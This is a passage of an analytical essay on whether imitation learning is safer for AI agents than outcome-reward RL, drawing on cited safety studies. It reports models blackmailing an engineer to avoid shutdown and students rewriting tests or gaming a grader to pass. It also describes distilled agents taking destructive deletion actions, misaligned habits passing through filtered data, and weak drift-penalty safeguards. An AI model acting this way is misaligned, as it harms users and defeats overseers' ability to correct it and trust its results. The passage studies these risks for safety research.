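An earlier theorem, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), supports part of the argument. It applies to an imitator that can ask its demonstrator what to do and asks less often as it learns. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the theorem puts an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause it. An ordinary SFT agent has no demonstrator to ask, so the theorem does not cover it.

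Other advocates argue that a language agent can split a task into parts that a person understands, write down its reasoning and choose each step because a person would consider it sensible. Its knowledge of what people find acceptable then affects every step, and nobody has to reduce the goal to a measurable score. Weaker models can also handle the separate parts, and an overseer can read what they pass to each other. Long-horizon RL rewards only the final outcome, so the intermediate steps may become whatever works, even if a person can't follow them.

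Some researchers accept this reasoning but doubt that imitation is the best way to train the agent. They would have an overseer score each proposed action without waiting to see its consequences, which they expect to be about as safe as imitation and more likely to produce a competitive agent. Supporters of imitation reply that an agent trained for approval may find actions that merely look good to the overseer, while an agent trained to predict what a person would do has less incentive to leave the range of normal human behavior.

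*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) acknowledges that imitating safe people has safety benefits, but says there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. Both the safety and the limit arise because an imitator that never departs from human behavior cannot find either dangerous strategies or better ones that no person would have used.

### Copying a demonstrator with goals

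An agent that imitates someone who pursues goals may have to pursue those goals too. Suppose an agent learns from recordings of a programmer who always meets deadlines, then faces a project it can finish on time only by skipping a security review. No recording shows this situation. To predict what the programmer would do, the agent has to work out which actions would meet the deadline and which of those the programmer would accept. If it predicts that the programmer would skip the review, it skips the review.

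Supporters answer that a goal copied from a person is less dangerous, because an imitator that becomes more capable should only get better at resembling the person as they were when recorded, not at achieving that person's aims. An imitator could also stop and ask when it is unsure what the person would do, though SFT on completed recordings does not by itself teach it to.

Cohen and Hutter answer more specific versions of the objection. One is that training might produce a model that follows the rule "do this as well as possible", because that is simpler than "do this as a person would". They reply that the model has to fit all the recordings, and even very careful human work looks nothing like seizing control of the world to make sure of the result. Another is that a model able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which might pursue its own ends. They reply that imitation requires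 only human-level planning, and that working out a plan inside a model does not carry it out. In an agent, however, software does carry out the actions the model writes, so this reply depends on those actions being ones a person would take.

That is hard to guarantee in situations no person has faced. Nobody has ever controlled humanity, so there is also no recording of what a person would do with that power, and some people might well use it. Having such power would be an extreme case of covariate shift for an imitator. Cohen and Hutter's argument is more convincing for an agent doing ordinary work than for one that has somehow acquired vast power, although they most want to rule out the second case.

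Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, objects that people are unsafe to imitate because they deceive others and try to preserve themselves. A system that learned those tendencies could be dangerous if it were far more capable than a person. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed instead building a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations rather than act in the world to imitate or please people.

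An investigation at Anthropic suggests that copying text can produce harmful behavior without any reward for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They considered whether Anthropic's own training had encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was that safety training had consisted mostly of chat. In a situation with tools, the model therefore relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably from science fiction.

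Pretraining is itself imitation, mostly of human text, and a student trained only on recordings of people would still start from a pretrained model. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on new stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misbehavior, although the stories were not about blackmail. The rate also fell during RL that targeted harmlessness. These results are indirect evidence about the cause of the misbehavior, but they count against the idea that removing outcome reward would remove all of it.

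### Cheating copied from a teacher

If the demonstrator is an RL-trained model, the argument from human behavior no longer applies. A model that copies the demonstrator perfectly will cheat as often as the demonstrator does.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly on short tasks. The model had to combine given numbers into a formula that equals a target. It received one file for the solution and another containing the test, so it could either solve the problem or rewrite the test to accept anything. The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, sometimes cheated without being told to, usually when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 recordings that passed the test, of which about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

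After SFT on these recordings, the students almost never cheated. Accurate imitation should have this result, because a student that copies a behavior occurring 1.2% of the time will show it about as often. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the students with GRPO, rewarding them mainly for passing the test. Two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, soon cheated in most attempts, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in the final evaluation. Neither learned to cheat when RL started from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after both stages, so the effect depends on the model.

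A habit this rare can take over because of how GRPO calculates advantage. The researchers used groups of eight attempts, so at a cheating rate of 1.2%, about 9% of groups would contain at least one cheat. If the other seven attempts fail, the cheat gets the largest possible advantage. SFT has no step that increases the habit in this way.

Filtering the recordings by test results had not helped, because the cheats passed the tests. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat from the recordings before SFT, the student hardly cheated at any point during RL and solved more problems honestly than under any other remedy they tried. They could identify the cheats because a program can check arithmetic exactly. In software repair, where the tests are often the only check, a developer would have to find the cheats some other way.

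Few comparable measurements exist for students trained only by SFT on long agent tasks. Long tasks offer more opportunities to cheat, and a student weaker than its teacher will get stuck more often, which is when o4-mini cheated. Such a student might therefore cheat more often than its teacher. Khalifa and colleagues' results show no sign of this, but each of their tasks took a single turn.

Imitation can also prepare a student to exploit a grader in less obvious ways. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model graded science answers against a list of requirements. The researchers fine-tuned one student on a teacher's answers written to meet those requirements, then trained it with RL. By step 600 of RL, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the student's answers for phrases such as those claiming it had met the requirements. When the researchers told the grader to ignore such claims, the student's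 score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For another student, which went through on-policy distillation before RL, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and the score hardly changed under the new grading instructions.

In on-policy distillation, however, the student writes the text that the teacher scores, so it can shift the teacher's predictions toward its own. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that students fell into repetition, which made the teacher predict more repetition. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the measured mismatch between student and teacher by a factor of 63 without improving the reasoning. Training without outcome reward can therefore still reward the wrong thing if something else scores what the student produces. SFT on fixed recordings avoids this problem because the student cannot change its targets.

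Outcome reward sometimes produces little cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested two models on programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. After RL on tasks the researchers had deliberately made exploitable, the models cheated 52% and 13% of the time. After ordinary RL on SWE-smith tasks, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. The safety advantage of imitation should therefore be largest where the tests are weak. Weak tests may be common, since Yao and colleagues found faults in most of the environments they examined.

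### Habits that survive filtering

A developer can search recorded trajectories for visible cheating, but a model trained on them seems to pick up some habits that aren't visible in the recordings. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. They report similar results for broadly misaligned behavior.

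Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, altered two chat models to different degrees and distilled each into student models using only harmless data. On 100 prompts that test resistance to harmful requests, the students consistently showed some of the altered behavior. With Llama-2, the behavior transferred only once the alteration exceeded a threshold.

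In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a copy of Llama 8B to delete things whenever it could, then had it plan actions for ordinary tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. They discarded any plan containing a word connected with deletion and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the roughly 145 that remained. They then tested this second model on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account with unusual login activity, where it could choose between destructive and harmless tools.

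The researchers also trained students on two control teachers, one that had learned from random harmless tasks and another that had learned from tasks in the same format as the deletion tasks but with reversible actions. In one version of the test, the agent chose only its first action. In the other, it could investigate over several turns, and the environment carried out its commands.

| Model | Destructive first action, one turn | Destructive first action, several turns | Several turns, ending in destruction |
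|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the one-turn result was unrelated to deletion. The teachers' plans were very short, so their students learned to act immediately, which is sometimes destructive. When the agents could investigate first, the control students' first actions were nearly as safe as the original model's, but the deleting teacher's student still started with a destructive action about a quarter of the time.

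The size of the effect is uncertain. The original abstract reported a deletion rate of 100% against 5%, from a test with only 20 tasks. The larger test gave an average of 35.5% across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, with individual rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also learned the behavior, with rates of 33.1% and 22.8%. When the student was a Qwen model instead of a Llama model, the average rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three runs fell below the original rate.

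The researchers ran a similar test with shell commands. Their teacher preferred `chmod`, which changes file permissions, to equally suitable alternatives. In the earlier 20-task test, students in the configurations with the clearest effect used `chmod` first in 30% to 55% of cases, compared with 0% to 10% for the original models. On Terminal-Bench, a student's first permission change gave everyone full access to a file in 2 of 26 tasks, which the researchers say could be chance.

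A stricter filter did not help. A language model that checked each plan for any hint of disposal removed one recording in 1,200, and the average deletion rate afterwards was 41.8%. Dang and colleagues could not find what passed on the tendency to delete. The actions visible in the filtered plans were, if anything, milder than those in the plans from the reversible-action teacher. The earlier filter may itself have introduced a signal, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and so changed which tasks remained.

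The experiment used an extreme teacher and very short plans, so it provides little evidence of how strongly a mild habit would transfer through long software recordings. The students also mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete something. The result should still worry developers who merge specialists, because the specialists usually start from the same weights as the student, and such transfer is clearest in that case. If an RL specialist had learned to exploit tests, removing every visible exploit from its recordings might not keep the student from acquiring the habit.

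### Demonstrating good conduct

Developers can also use imitation to teach an agent to behave well. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation like those in the test. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on new responses to similar situations, in which the assistant discussed its values and explained its choice, lowered the rate to about 3%, and more of this data lowered it to about 1%.

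A good score on a test that closely resembles the training does not show that the model will behave well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

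Training on examples of advice generalized better than direct training. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant explained what to do and why, without using tools or having anything at stake itself. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of direct training, and the model also did better on an audit. The quality of the explanations mattered most. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%.

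The same action can have many possible reasons, and a model that learns the wrong one will act differently from the demonstrator when the situation changes. For example, a person who leaves a file undeleted may be protecting a colleague's work or may not have noticed the file.

Kutasov and colleagues don't present this as a reason to avoid RL. They used the same situations in RL with similar effects, and the improvements from training on documents about Claude's values lasted through later RL. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it.

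### Avoided and inherited risks

Reward-free imitation would avoid the process that raised the rate of one habit from 1.2% to 96%. The agent would still pick up the faults of the people recorded and keep whatever the base model had absorbed in pretraining. Imitation also wouldn't stop an agent from cheating on purpose. A capable imitator told in its instructions that only the tests count could work out a shortcut from what it knows about programming, even if it had never received a reward.

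Distillation avoids that process only in the student's own training, since the teacher has already been through it. But it gives a developer a finished set of recordings to inspect before training begins, whereas during RL a new trick can appear at any update. Inspection catches visible cheats, and Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest that removing them is worth the effort. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations to find habits that inspection misses.

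Most developers follow imitation with RL, which brings back the pressure created by outcome reward. A common safeguard is the drift penalty described earlier, which keeps the agent close to the model that RL started from. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this is unreliable when that model is itself an imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator whose predictions of its demonstrator are uncertain gives some probability to many actions, including ones the demonstrator would never take. RL can then favor one of those actions while incurring only a small penalty, so the safeguard is weakest in the situations where the agent has the least human behavior to learn from.
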